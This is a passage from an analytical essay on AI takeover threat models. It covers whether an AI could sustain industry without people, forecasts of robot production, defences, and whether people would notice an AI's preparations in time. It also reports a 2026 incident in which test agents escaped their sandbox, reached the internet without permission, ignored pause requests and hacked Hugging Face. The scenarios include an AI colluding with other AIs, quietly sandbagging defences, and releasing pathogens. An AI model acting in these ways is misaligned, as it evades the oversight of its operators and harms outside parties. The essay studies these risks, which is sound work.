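Lee's best argument concerns tacit knowledge. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down.

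Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that later AIs may learn well enough to manage without it, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

Cotra's first answer depends on how much there is to gain from automation. Lee asked whether human workers really limit a chip factory's output. Replacing them would save thousands of salaries, but he suspected that the routine work is already automated and that the remaining staff fix machines when they break. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion, added that plans to make chips in America keep running into a shortage of trained workers.

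Lee agreed that new factories would be very profitable, but this may support his argument as much as Cotra's. If American factories are short of Taiwanese expertise, tacit knowledge is as hard to transfer as he says, even when the two companies or teams want to share it. Such a shortage would also mean that someone would pay a great deal for an AI with that expertise. The trial with biology beginners found that some supposedly tacit skills are easy to learn from videos. An AI could not learn a chip factory's settings that way because they are trade secrets, but an AI that the manufacturer installed in the factory could watch every fault and repair.

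Cotra's second answer is harder to assess. Trial and error works for an AI that can recover from its mistakes, and in a chip factory each mistake wastes materials and time. An AI could make thousands of mistakes while people were still alive and the grid was still running, but if it had just killed everyone, it would have to learn while its power supply was failing.

Collier also asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where training an AI for one niche job is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as one language model learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time.

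### The last 1 per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest. A specialised robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid one, but it needs someone to bring it parts. As companies expand, they add more people along with more robots. Lee's examples of work that still needs people are climbing telephone poles, logging, and crawling under buildings to connect cables. Such jobs are also scattered. If a mine in Chile has a task that robots can't do, someone has to be at that mine.

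Neither Cotra nor Lee knows how many people today's AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like somebody to count the people the whole industry needs, and to repeat the count as automation spreads.

Suppose 30 million people do this work. If AIs and robots took over 99 per cent of it, 300,000 people would remain. To get down to 3,000, they would have to take over 99.99 per cent. If the industry also grew tenfold, it would need ten times as many people at the same level of automation. The work is also spread across many places, and a post that someone must fill day and night takes about five workers. Even 2,000 such posts around the world would require 10,000 people.

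Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population might soon need only a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could tell them what to do. Lee thought such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but that it would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions. He also hoped those people wouldn't accept the arrangement.

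The number of workers an AI needs matters because tens of millions of workers have power over whoever depends on them. They can strike, sabotage equipment or leave, and an AI would need something like a government to keep them at work. Cotra points out that if the AI needed only thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The AI could gather them in a few guarded places and feed them from a warehouse. The rest of humanity could then no longer stop the AI by refusing to work.

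The people an AI still relies on have more bargaining power if their knowledge makes them hard to replace. A thousand engineers whom nobody can replace are in a strong position, but if the AI only needs a thousand people to carry boxes and follow instructions through an earpiece, it can find others.

### A few salvaged chips and two robots

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI risk, thinks an AI could survive human extinction with almost no industry. He imagines that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years, and Byrnes has seen reports of GPUs lasting for decades. The AI would keep its chips clean and unusually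 cool. It could find more chips in ordinary houses and, he thinks, hundreds of millions in data centres.

The robots would not need to be sophisticated. Byrnes points to machines that students have built for about $20,000, which can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control. He grants that learning to make chips would take a long time, but with no people left, the AI would not have to hurry.

An AI could also make chips with electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons. Byrnes thinks the equipment is far easier to build than the most advanced machines that use light. The method is much too slow for commercial production, but an AI that didn't care about cost could make up for this by filling enormous warehouses with machines.

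Byrnes was answering a critic who had said that panels, chips and robots all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic had also guessed that AIs that had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. After reading the example, the critic objected that the grid would fail within days and that nothing else could run without it. Byrnes answered that he had included solar panels to avoid needing a grid, and that a competent engineer could connect one to a chip with car batteries and wire. The critic admitted having missed this and agreed that, under those assumptions, an AI could rebuild, painfully and slowly.

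Byrnes is right on the narrow question. Solar panels and chips last longer than a few months, and the example shows that a small enough AI can keep running after the grid fails. But no calculation supports the guess of centuries.

Today's models, however, are too large for household hardware. A trillion-weight model needs a server with eight H100s, and a household graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory would hold about 3 per cent of it. The server also needs a lot of power. A rooftop solar panel produces about 400 watts in full sun but perhaps 70 on average over day and night, so one H100 at full load needs about ten panels, and the eight-chip server needs at least 80, plus batteries. Two clumsy robots could probably set these up eventually, provided they didn't break down first. Byrnes expects future AI to run on far less hardware, perhaps one chip for each human equivalent, and his argument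 depends heavily on that.

He also assumes that nobody survives. Any survivors would have good reason to smash solar panels, and two robots could not guard many panels.

### What each side must assume

People who argue that an AI wouldn't cause human extinction because doing so would be suicidal must assume that it cares about its future, understands what keeps it running, and would be acting before it had machines to replace us. The last assumption becomes less plausible as robots take over more jobs. According to Scientific American, the RAND team thought an AI would need to operate without human support to cause extinction, and companies have good commercial reasons to build much of that independence.

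Cotra must assume that automation reaches the dull and scattered jobs as well as the profitable ones within a few years of AIs becoming able to do them. Lee's view depends on the last 1 per cent staying difficult even for AIs much better at engineering than the people who have failed to automate it. His record with delivery robots supports him for the near future, but it is weak evidence about fifty years from now.

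People can worry about AI takeover without believing that AI systems could soon maintain themselves. As the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND, an AI that had taken control for good would be in no hurry, so it could keep people working in the power stations and replace them over decades. Lee's forecast of fifty years would then be an estimate of how long the AI would need people. Cotra's forecast of ten years would be much more dangerous, because people might lose their leverage over the AI before they had learned to control it. Lee and Cotra both said that the arrival of cheap, durable humanoid robots in large numbers would be an important sign of which forecast is closer. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of precision parts currently limits production to about 500,000 a year.

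## How fast could robots and factories be built?

Cotra and Lee both want to track how many humanoid robots companies make, and Lee also wants to know how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. Other kinds of robots are already common. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 new ones that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are arms that stay in one place and repeat a programmed movement. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). That is growth of about 7 per cent a year.

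### Robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a far smaller base. Epoch AI estimates 2025 output for each kind of robot and its doubling time since 2022.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

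Counts of humanoid robots shipped in 2026 vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of the year: more than 22,000 worldwide according to Counterpoint Research, 19,100 according to Smart Analytics Global, and over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone according to a Chinese industry alliance. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports that Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the full year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000, and half a million by 2030. The Smart Analytics Global forecast implies that shipments will double only about every 16 months after 2026.

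It is unclear how much work humanoid robots do. Epoch AI thinks most buyers want them for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 per cent of shipments go to industrial and commercial uses, but Counterpoint expects those uses to overtake entertainment and research only over the next five years. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes a wide gap between what pilot projects demonstrate and what makes commercial sense at scale.

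Damon Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes on their own. Factories also want robots to be reliable. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, the roboticist Melonie Wise explains that a factory running at 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Many customers therefore expect 99.99 per cent reliability, which means losing only about three minutes a month. Wise says that the robot maker Agility has reached that level in certain jobs, but not with a robot that switches between many jobs.

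In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd put the usual price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized one for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to make its full-sized one for $20,000.

Todd assumes that a robot working day and night will last three years. In *how quickly could robots scale up*, a discussion of his post on the LessWrong forum, one reader thought the first useful robots might wear out after a year. Both figures are guesses. When output doubles every six months, about three quarters of all the robots ever made are less than a year old, so few have had time to wear out.

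### Working machines that spread slowly

Lee's doubts come from the slow spread of Starship's delivery robots and Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo opened its taxis to the public around Phoenix in 2020. At the end of 2025, Waymo and Starship each had only a few thousand vehicles. As Lee says, Waymo's technology now basically works, but the company still needs years to build cars and get permission to run them in new places.

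A proponent can answer that a taxi that makes a mistake may kill a stranger, whereas a factory can fence off a robot. Wise's account partly undercuts this answer. She says driverless cars and drones spread as fast as they did because regulators had few rules for them, but humanoids will face safety rules that already exist for industrial machines. The taxis also show that a well-funded owner may still expand slowly when each new city brings unfamiliar problems, though they are weaker evidence about a robot that does the same job in a thousand identical factories.

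The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a more basic objection, which Clara Collier summarised for Cotra and Lee. He argues that human touch is so complicated that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Collier added the usual reply, that a robot can make up for poor touch with other senses, as driverless cars make up for poor vision with radar and lasers.

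Cotra asked whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls with mass production. If nobody can build one at any price, better hands may require an invention. Lee conceded that good hands may matter less than he had suggested. He thought large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Binder similarly points out that amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch.

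Better hands would also slow production. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators (the parts that move the joints) in each hand. Epoch AI calculates that if most makers copied this design, each robot might need three times as many precision gears, which are already the scarcest part.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Lee expects that 10 to 20 years after the first humanoid robot that can really replace a person, there will be 100 million to a billion of them.

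Suppose factories make 10,000 robots a year at first and double their output every *d* years. They make 10,000 × *d* robots in the first period and twice as many in the next, so after *n* periods the total is 10,000 × *d* × (2^*n* − 1). The total reaches 100 million in 13.3 years if output doubles every year, 7.1 years if it doubles every six months, and 3.8 years if it doubles every three months.

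Lee's range therefore corresponds to a doubling every 9 to 19 months, which is not slow. Cotra asked him whether extrapolating would be right if everybody agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once such growth has started, but that repairs could still make the forecast wrong. So Lee and Cotra disagree less about how fast production will grow than about when that growth starts. Yearly doubling from the roughly 50,000 humanoids of 2026 would take 11 years to reach 100 million, but if those robots are too clumsy to count, this growth has not started yet.

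The next table shows how many years it takes to have 100 million working robots under less favourable conditions.

| Output doubles every | Robots never wear out | Robots last a year | Robots last a month | Robots never wear out, but output stops growing at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.3 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| 6 months | 7.1 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 14.5 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 12.2 |

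Short working lives make little difference to the number of robots while output is growing, because most of the robots are new, but they matter once growth stops. Maintaining a population of 100 million robots takes 33 million replacements a year if each robot lasts three years, and 100 million if each lasts one. If output stayed at 10 million a year and robots lasted three years, the population would level off at 30 million.

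Repairs are a separate cost, for which Todd allows a third of a robot's price each year. One of his readers on LessWrong replied that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, compared with 45,000 for the average American's car, and would need perhaps 220 per cent of its price in maintenance each year. At that rate, a $10,000 robot would need $22,000 of maintenance a year, or about $2.50 an hour. Robot labour would still be cheap, but somebody would have to do the repairs. Another commenter describes flights to Monterrey, a Mexican factory city, full of technicians travelling to service automated machinery.

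In the last column of the table, a ceiling on production causes far more delay than wear does. It also removes most of the benefit of growing quickly, since the fastest-growing case takes 12 years instead of 4. The most likely cause of a ceiling is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Epoch AI estimates that the world could now make parts for about 500,000 humanoids a year, based on the supply of two kinds of reducer and assuming that no other industry gets any. But reducers are much easier to make than chips. They don't need clean rooms, and Chinese firms are expanding quickly. Epoch AI thinks output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly soared, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

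Minerals would become a problem later. Todd relayed a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which implies that 100 million a year would use all of it. With yearly doubling, output would be about 80 million a year when the total number of robots passed 100 million. With doubling every three months, it would be more than 300 million a year, so a faster build-out would need far more lithium at once. Some robots could plug into the wall or use other types of batteries, but new mines usually take years to open.

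Factories also take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a new one takes six to nine months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. A company that doubles its output every year and needs nine months to build a factory must plan for 1.7 times its current output when construction starts. If it doubles its output every three months, it must plan for eight times its current output, or 256 times if construction takes two years. Few investors would fund that much capacity based on a forecast, though an AI with enough money of its own might.

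Factory buildings are less of an obstacle than one might expect. Epoch AI calculates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

### Converting car factories

Proponents of fast growth often point to the Second World War, when car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft. According to Epoch AI, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the mobilisation, doubling about every eight months, and tank production grew 4.5-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Synthetic rubber production grew slightly faster than tank production, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing, even with a government paying for it. The war in Ukraine produced a smaller surge, with American and European output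 of artillery shells growing 1.7-fold a year.

None of these cases comes close to doubling every three months, which is 16-fold growth in a year. These cases may still understate what is possible, because a robot that could do most manual work would be worth more to its maker than a tank. But a company could not order whole industries to change what they made, the way wartime governments could.

Todd estimates that car factories converted to making robots could reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes in total, and he assumes that a robot weighs 80 kilograms and that half of the industry's capacity is lost in the conversion. Without converted car plants, he thinks growth from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

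Weight is a poor way to compare a car with a robot. A billion humanoids would need about 6 billion planetary reducers, the kind used in their thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year. Another of Todd's readers argued that the car factory itself is rarely the bottleneck. It depends on layers of suppliers, and a shortage of one memory chip can stop the whole line. This reader expected precise, many-jointed machines to take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production.

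Epoch AI's forecast is much lower than Todd's. Epoch assumes that robots become extremely useful at the end of 2027 and estimates how many humanoids the world could be making by the end of 2030. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only with unusual luck. The forecast assumes that humans run the expansion and leaves out robots that help build robots. Todd guesses that expansion could go 2 to 10 times faster than in the past with a superintelligent AI's help, but he doesn't derive that range from anything.

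*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors, describes such an expansion. In 2028 a superintelligent AI plans new factories in special economic zones, where the American and Chinese governments have waived the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and high pay attracts people who have lost their jobs to AI. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. If these were all humanoids, output would have to double every three to four months from its 2026 level. The number is less surprising if it includes simpler machines, since the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year.

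The zones depend on human workers at first. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a superintelligent AI could hire people who know nothing about construction, watch them through their phones and tell them where each part goes. This would help most where skilled builders are scarce, as in America. It would help less in staffing the factories, where Epoch AI thinks most jobs need no advanced skills and companies could train people during the year it takes to build the plant.

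The beginners in the biology trial got at most modest help from AI, which gives some reason to doubt that AI could guide new workers. But those beginners had to know what to ask, while an AI that watched every movement could correct mistakes as they happened. It could not give a new worker a welder's steady hand, so managers would probably still have to divide the work into simple tasks.

### An industrial explosion

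Eventually the robots could make the factories, mines and power stations that produce more robots. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, divides it into three phases. First, AIs direct human labour, as Kokotajlo describes. Then machines copy themselves without human help, and in the last phase they build things atom by atom. The paper also discusses a case for doubling times as short as a week, and how natural resources might limit growth.

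Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate the speed of an automated economy from official statistics. American input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry has. Binder adds the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers, then asks how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested its output in more machines. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for the time it takes to build things.

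Some output would go to feeding and housing people. Reinvesting only half would give a doubling time of 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen that to closer to two years. Scarce minerals matter little in the calculation because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result.

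Binder's strongest assumption is that AIs can do all human work, including physical work once they have machines to control. If they can't, he argues, workers freed from automated jobs can do the rest. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. By the same reasoning, Lee's last 1 per cent would limit growth only after a hundredfold expansion. But displaced workers would have to be able to learn the remaining jobs and be willing to go where those jobs were. An AI at odds with people could not count on that willingness, and an economy that used every available worker for its remaining tasks would depend on them completely.

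Binder also expects a slow start. Factories for automated machinery barely exist today, so everyone would compete for the same machine tools and construction workers. Total production would take several years to double. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in the next two. Within a few years, though, robot output would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year.

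Robots can multiply faster than the economy at first because building them takes only a small share of its resources. At 80 kilograms each, 100 million robots weigh 8 million tonnes, about 6 per cent of the weight of all the cars made in a year. A government or a rich company could divert that much material from other uses. Once robot makers were using a large share of the world's steel, electricity and machine tools, robot production could grow only as fast as those industries did.

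Much shorter doubling times depend on machines that nobody has built. A reader on LessWrong estimated that small robots could copy themselves in five weeks, because small machines work faster than large ones. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks and algae in a few hours, so physics must allow a robot economy to do the same, though he meant this as an upper limit on speed. Grass shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly from sunlight, water and air, but it doesn't make steel or computer chips. The doubts about Yudkowsky's nanofactory also apply to machines that would copy themselves as grass does.

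| Estimate | Doubling time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| American fighters and tanks in the Second World War | 5.5 to 8 months | A government redirects industry |
| Todd's converted car factories | 3.6 months | Car makers turn half their capacity, by weight, into robots within five years |
| *AI 2027* | 3 to 4 months | A superintelligent AI plans the work, governments waive rules, and all the robots are humanoids |
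| Binder's automated economy | 12 months, or 20 if it reinvests only half | AIs can do all human work, using American production methods of 2017 |
| Small robots | 5 weeks | Robots a quarter of the size work four times as fast, with a machinist's skill |
| Kokotajlo's upper limit | Weeks to hours | Machines copy themselves as plants do |

A doubling every six to twelve months therefore has some support from history and from Binder's tables, if the robots are good enough and people allow the factories to be built. Growth as fast as in *AI 2027* has no precedent in the manufacture of complicated machines, and whether it is possible depends on how much a more intelligent planner could speed up the work.

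### Which delays could intelligence shorten?

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, separates two delays that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power slows the improvement of AI, while building times and regulation slow its effect on the economy. In the scenario, better researchers reduce the first delay by using computing power more efficiently. Factories would still take time to build, although a very capable AI might shorten that time.

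Intelligence should help most with the robots' software. Once one robot has learned to fit a car door, every robot of the same model can have that skill the same day. A better designer might also find a way to use fewer reducers or a simpler hand. Epoch AI mentions that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, which suggests that clever control can make up for crude hardware. An AI could also save months by planning deliveries well, noticing shortages early and catching design errors before construction starts.

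Some steps in building robots and factories would be hard for an AI to speed up. Concrete still has to set, ships still take weeks to cross an ocean, and a gear-cutting machine can cut only so many gears in a day. More of these machines would help, but someone has to make them too. As with laboratory tests, an AI could run more steps at the same time, but it would waste more work when a design turned out to be wrong.

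Testing for wear is especially hard to speed up. A thousand robots running for a day provide a thousand days of experience, but they don't show which part will fail in the third year. Engineers can age parts faster by running them hotter or under heavier loads, but only if they already know roughly how the parts fail, which they may not with a new design. An AI that doubled production every three months would have made nearly all of its 100 million robots before the oldest were four years old, so a fault that appeared after three years could affect almost every robot it had.

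## Would the preparations be noticed and stopped in time?

Building 100 million robots would take nearly four years even if output doubled every three months. Critics expect delays like this to give people time to notice an AI building factories, testing weapons or recruiting helpers, and to stop it before it is ready.

People can stop an AI's preparations in time only if the activity leaves traces, somebody understands what the traces mean, and somebody then responds effectively. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a preparation leaves traces 95 per cent of the time, people interpret them correctly half the time, and their response works half the time. People would then stop only about 24 per cent of such preparations (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5), even though nearly all of them left traces. A long plan would give people more than one chance to stop it. Still, a critic who shows that a chip factory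 is hard to hide has established only the first of the three conditions.

### Rehearsing for a world without people

An AI that planned to survive without people would want to practise making chips and running a power grid first, and AI Impacts expects that practice to reveal its plan.

A modern chip factory is hard to hide because it is enormous, uses as much electricity as a town and needs machines from ASML, which knows all its customers. But if a company owned the factory, an AI's preparations there would look like ordinary automation.

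A rehearsal of the whole system would be harder to explain. The AI would have to run mines, refineries, power stations, chip factories and repair robots together for months without workers or outside deliveries, and hardly any business would pay for that. AI Impacts imagines people asking for something similar, such as a design for self-replicating space probes, and calls this an obviously dangerous request.

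An AI could avoid the full rehearsal by testing each part in a different company, but it would then not know whether the parts worked together. One reader complained that the post leaves out the AI's perspective, and therefore partial remedies like this one. A patient AI could also stockpile spare parts, or keep some technicians alive until it had fixed the remaining faults. The rehearsal argument is therefore a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction that nobody saw coming, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover in which people stay at work.

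### Defences that improve too

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI that runs the world releases a dozen quietly spreading diseases in major cities in mid-2030. They infect almost everyone before a chemical spray sets them off, and drones kill the few survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay about the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

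He estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, instant tests that prompt infected people to stay at home might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined reduction of 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so these defences would lower that number to 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. But this assumes that everybody has the defences. If half of all infections happened in places without them, each patient would still infect about eight people on average.

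Buterin doesn't expect people to get through such an attack unharmed, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His argument requires that the leading AI does not control everybody's police and armed forces, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control what people read so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He is fairly hopeful about the hacking condition, because programmers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He grants that in the short term an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws.

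*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that defences of this kind would also work against a criminal, a rogue state or an AI company using an obedient AI to seize power.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepted that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He also agreed that a friendly AI could prepare against any particular weapon. But in his scenario no friendly AI of similar strength exists, and the hostile one has already won the trust of its developer and the American government. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in advance. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

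Kokotajlo also feared that defenders six months behind would lose, perhaps because the stronger AI thought of a plan that they had missed. Tom Davidson answered that six months matters little if building physical infrastructure takes years. The growth rates for robots partly support him, because a late start matters less when industry grows slowly. If both sides grow equally fast and the defenders start six months late, they have 71 per cent of the attacker's output when output doubles every year, but only 25 per cent when it doubles every three months. The slower growth doesn't help the defenders if the attacker can win with software or a disease before factories matter.

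Defenders also have to keep their sensors running and their filters clean every day, while a patient AI can wait to attack until a week when they haven't. Buterin's point about deterrence partly answers this, since an AI that cannot be sure the defenses have lapsed may decide not to try.

### An AI for everyone

Lee thinks the defenders may not be behind at all. He writes in Understanding AI that a human loses to the best chess software, but a human with her own chess software has a much fairer game. He argues that most people will probably have a strong AI on their side, because the world has far more computing power than one copy of a model can use efficiently. A company that wants to profit from a new model will therefore run many copies for many customers.

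This works in chess because the two programs have nothing to gain from each other. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion with Kokotajlo, doubted that the same would be true of advanced AIs. Even if there were hundreds of companies, they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data, so the systems might share a fault. People would also be relying on those systems to invent the defences. Lukas Finnveden thought that if several AIs were hostile and none were friendly, they would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

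Someone else suggested that one hostile AI might do better by betraying the others and helping people in return for, say, 80 per cent of everything. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce the bargain or check that the AI meant to keep it. That is a serious problem for a lasting deal, but an AI that feared betrayal might still expose its rivals, and people could check what it revealed.

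Davidson and Kokotajlo debated whether people would notice an AI that quietly neglected the defences most likely to stop it. Davidson proposed comparing the AI's 50 most promising ideas with those of human experts. If the AI had left out an excellent idea, its developers would have some evidence against it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo compared this to the public's view of OpenAI. Outsiders can think of many things the company should do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and it does few of them, but people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. An AI could likewise generously fund many impressive projects and leave out the ones that mattered. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what the evidence from Davidson's check meant.

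### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, people had to examine such traces after a real incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and mostly no contact with each other. They found ways to get both, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

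OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds the alarm in June.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on an internal server | Nobody is known to have reacted |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw cases of this in late May |
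| 27 June | Used their notes to help them move through the network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff repaired it, and testing resumed |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | The tests went on |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July |
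| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research system | Another alarm led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents used their message board to carry out the attack together.

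OpenAI discovered partly by luck which agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI had been affected. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again because its investigators had found some Hugging Face credentials that needed cancelling. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same agents.

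The agents left many traces. They crashed a server and wrote down their reasoning in readable English, and one noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". People mainly failed to connect these traces. The managers handling the July outage didn't know about the unauthorised internet access that another team had seen in May, and the staff on duty in June thought a serious warning needed no action. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. But to measure what the models could do, it had run these tests with fewer safeguards.

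Acting was easier once OpenAI knew what had happened, because it owned the computers. It stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. People had made the repair in early July without understanding what had happened. It removed the agents' messages and the access they had gained, but by 8 July the agents had found another way in.

### What kind of test was this?

The agents were trying to pass their test, not preparing a takeover. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously while it worked out what it could do. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring would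 also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking for no benefit.

An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have been quieter, so detection may be harder than this case suggests. But OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, and the agents coordinated poorly. They got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Elkus had complained that only the humans meet friction in takeover stories, but in this case the agents met a lot of it too.

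The breach gives some support to people who doubt that AIs would police each other. OpenAI found that agents did not reliably distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents running a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined part of the attack, and according to Axios a third model used access that earlier agents had left behind. All three models came from the same company, so the breach is weak evidence about whether a rival company's AI would have refused. None of the three had the job of guarding against the others.

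Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and into a user's account at a service that OpenAI has not named. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Companies can disclose only the incidents they find, so nobody knows how many others there were.

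### Factories break no rules

People have very little time to stop an attack carried out in software. According to Willison, the agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of its servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI took ten weeks from the agents' first note to understand what they were doing. That is far too slow to stop an attack that takes hours, but a robot factory takes at least six months to build, even in China, so an equally slow investigation would still finish before the factory opened.

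Investigators would need a reason to look, though. Hugging Face looked for an intruder because somebody had broken into its servers. A robot factory with permits and paying customers has no victim to complain, and if AIs are running hundreds of ordinary factories by then, one more will hardly stand out. The danger might be in a few hidden lines of the robots' software, so inspectors who watched the construction by satellite would learn almost nothing. A secret weapons laboratory would be easier to recognize once somebody got inside, because it has no innocent explanation.

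The incidents provide no evidence about human helpers, because the agents had none. An accomplice can report a plan that no monitoring tool would recognise, but can explain away a suspicious delivery when a machine could not.

### What could a government do?

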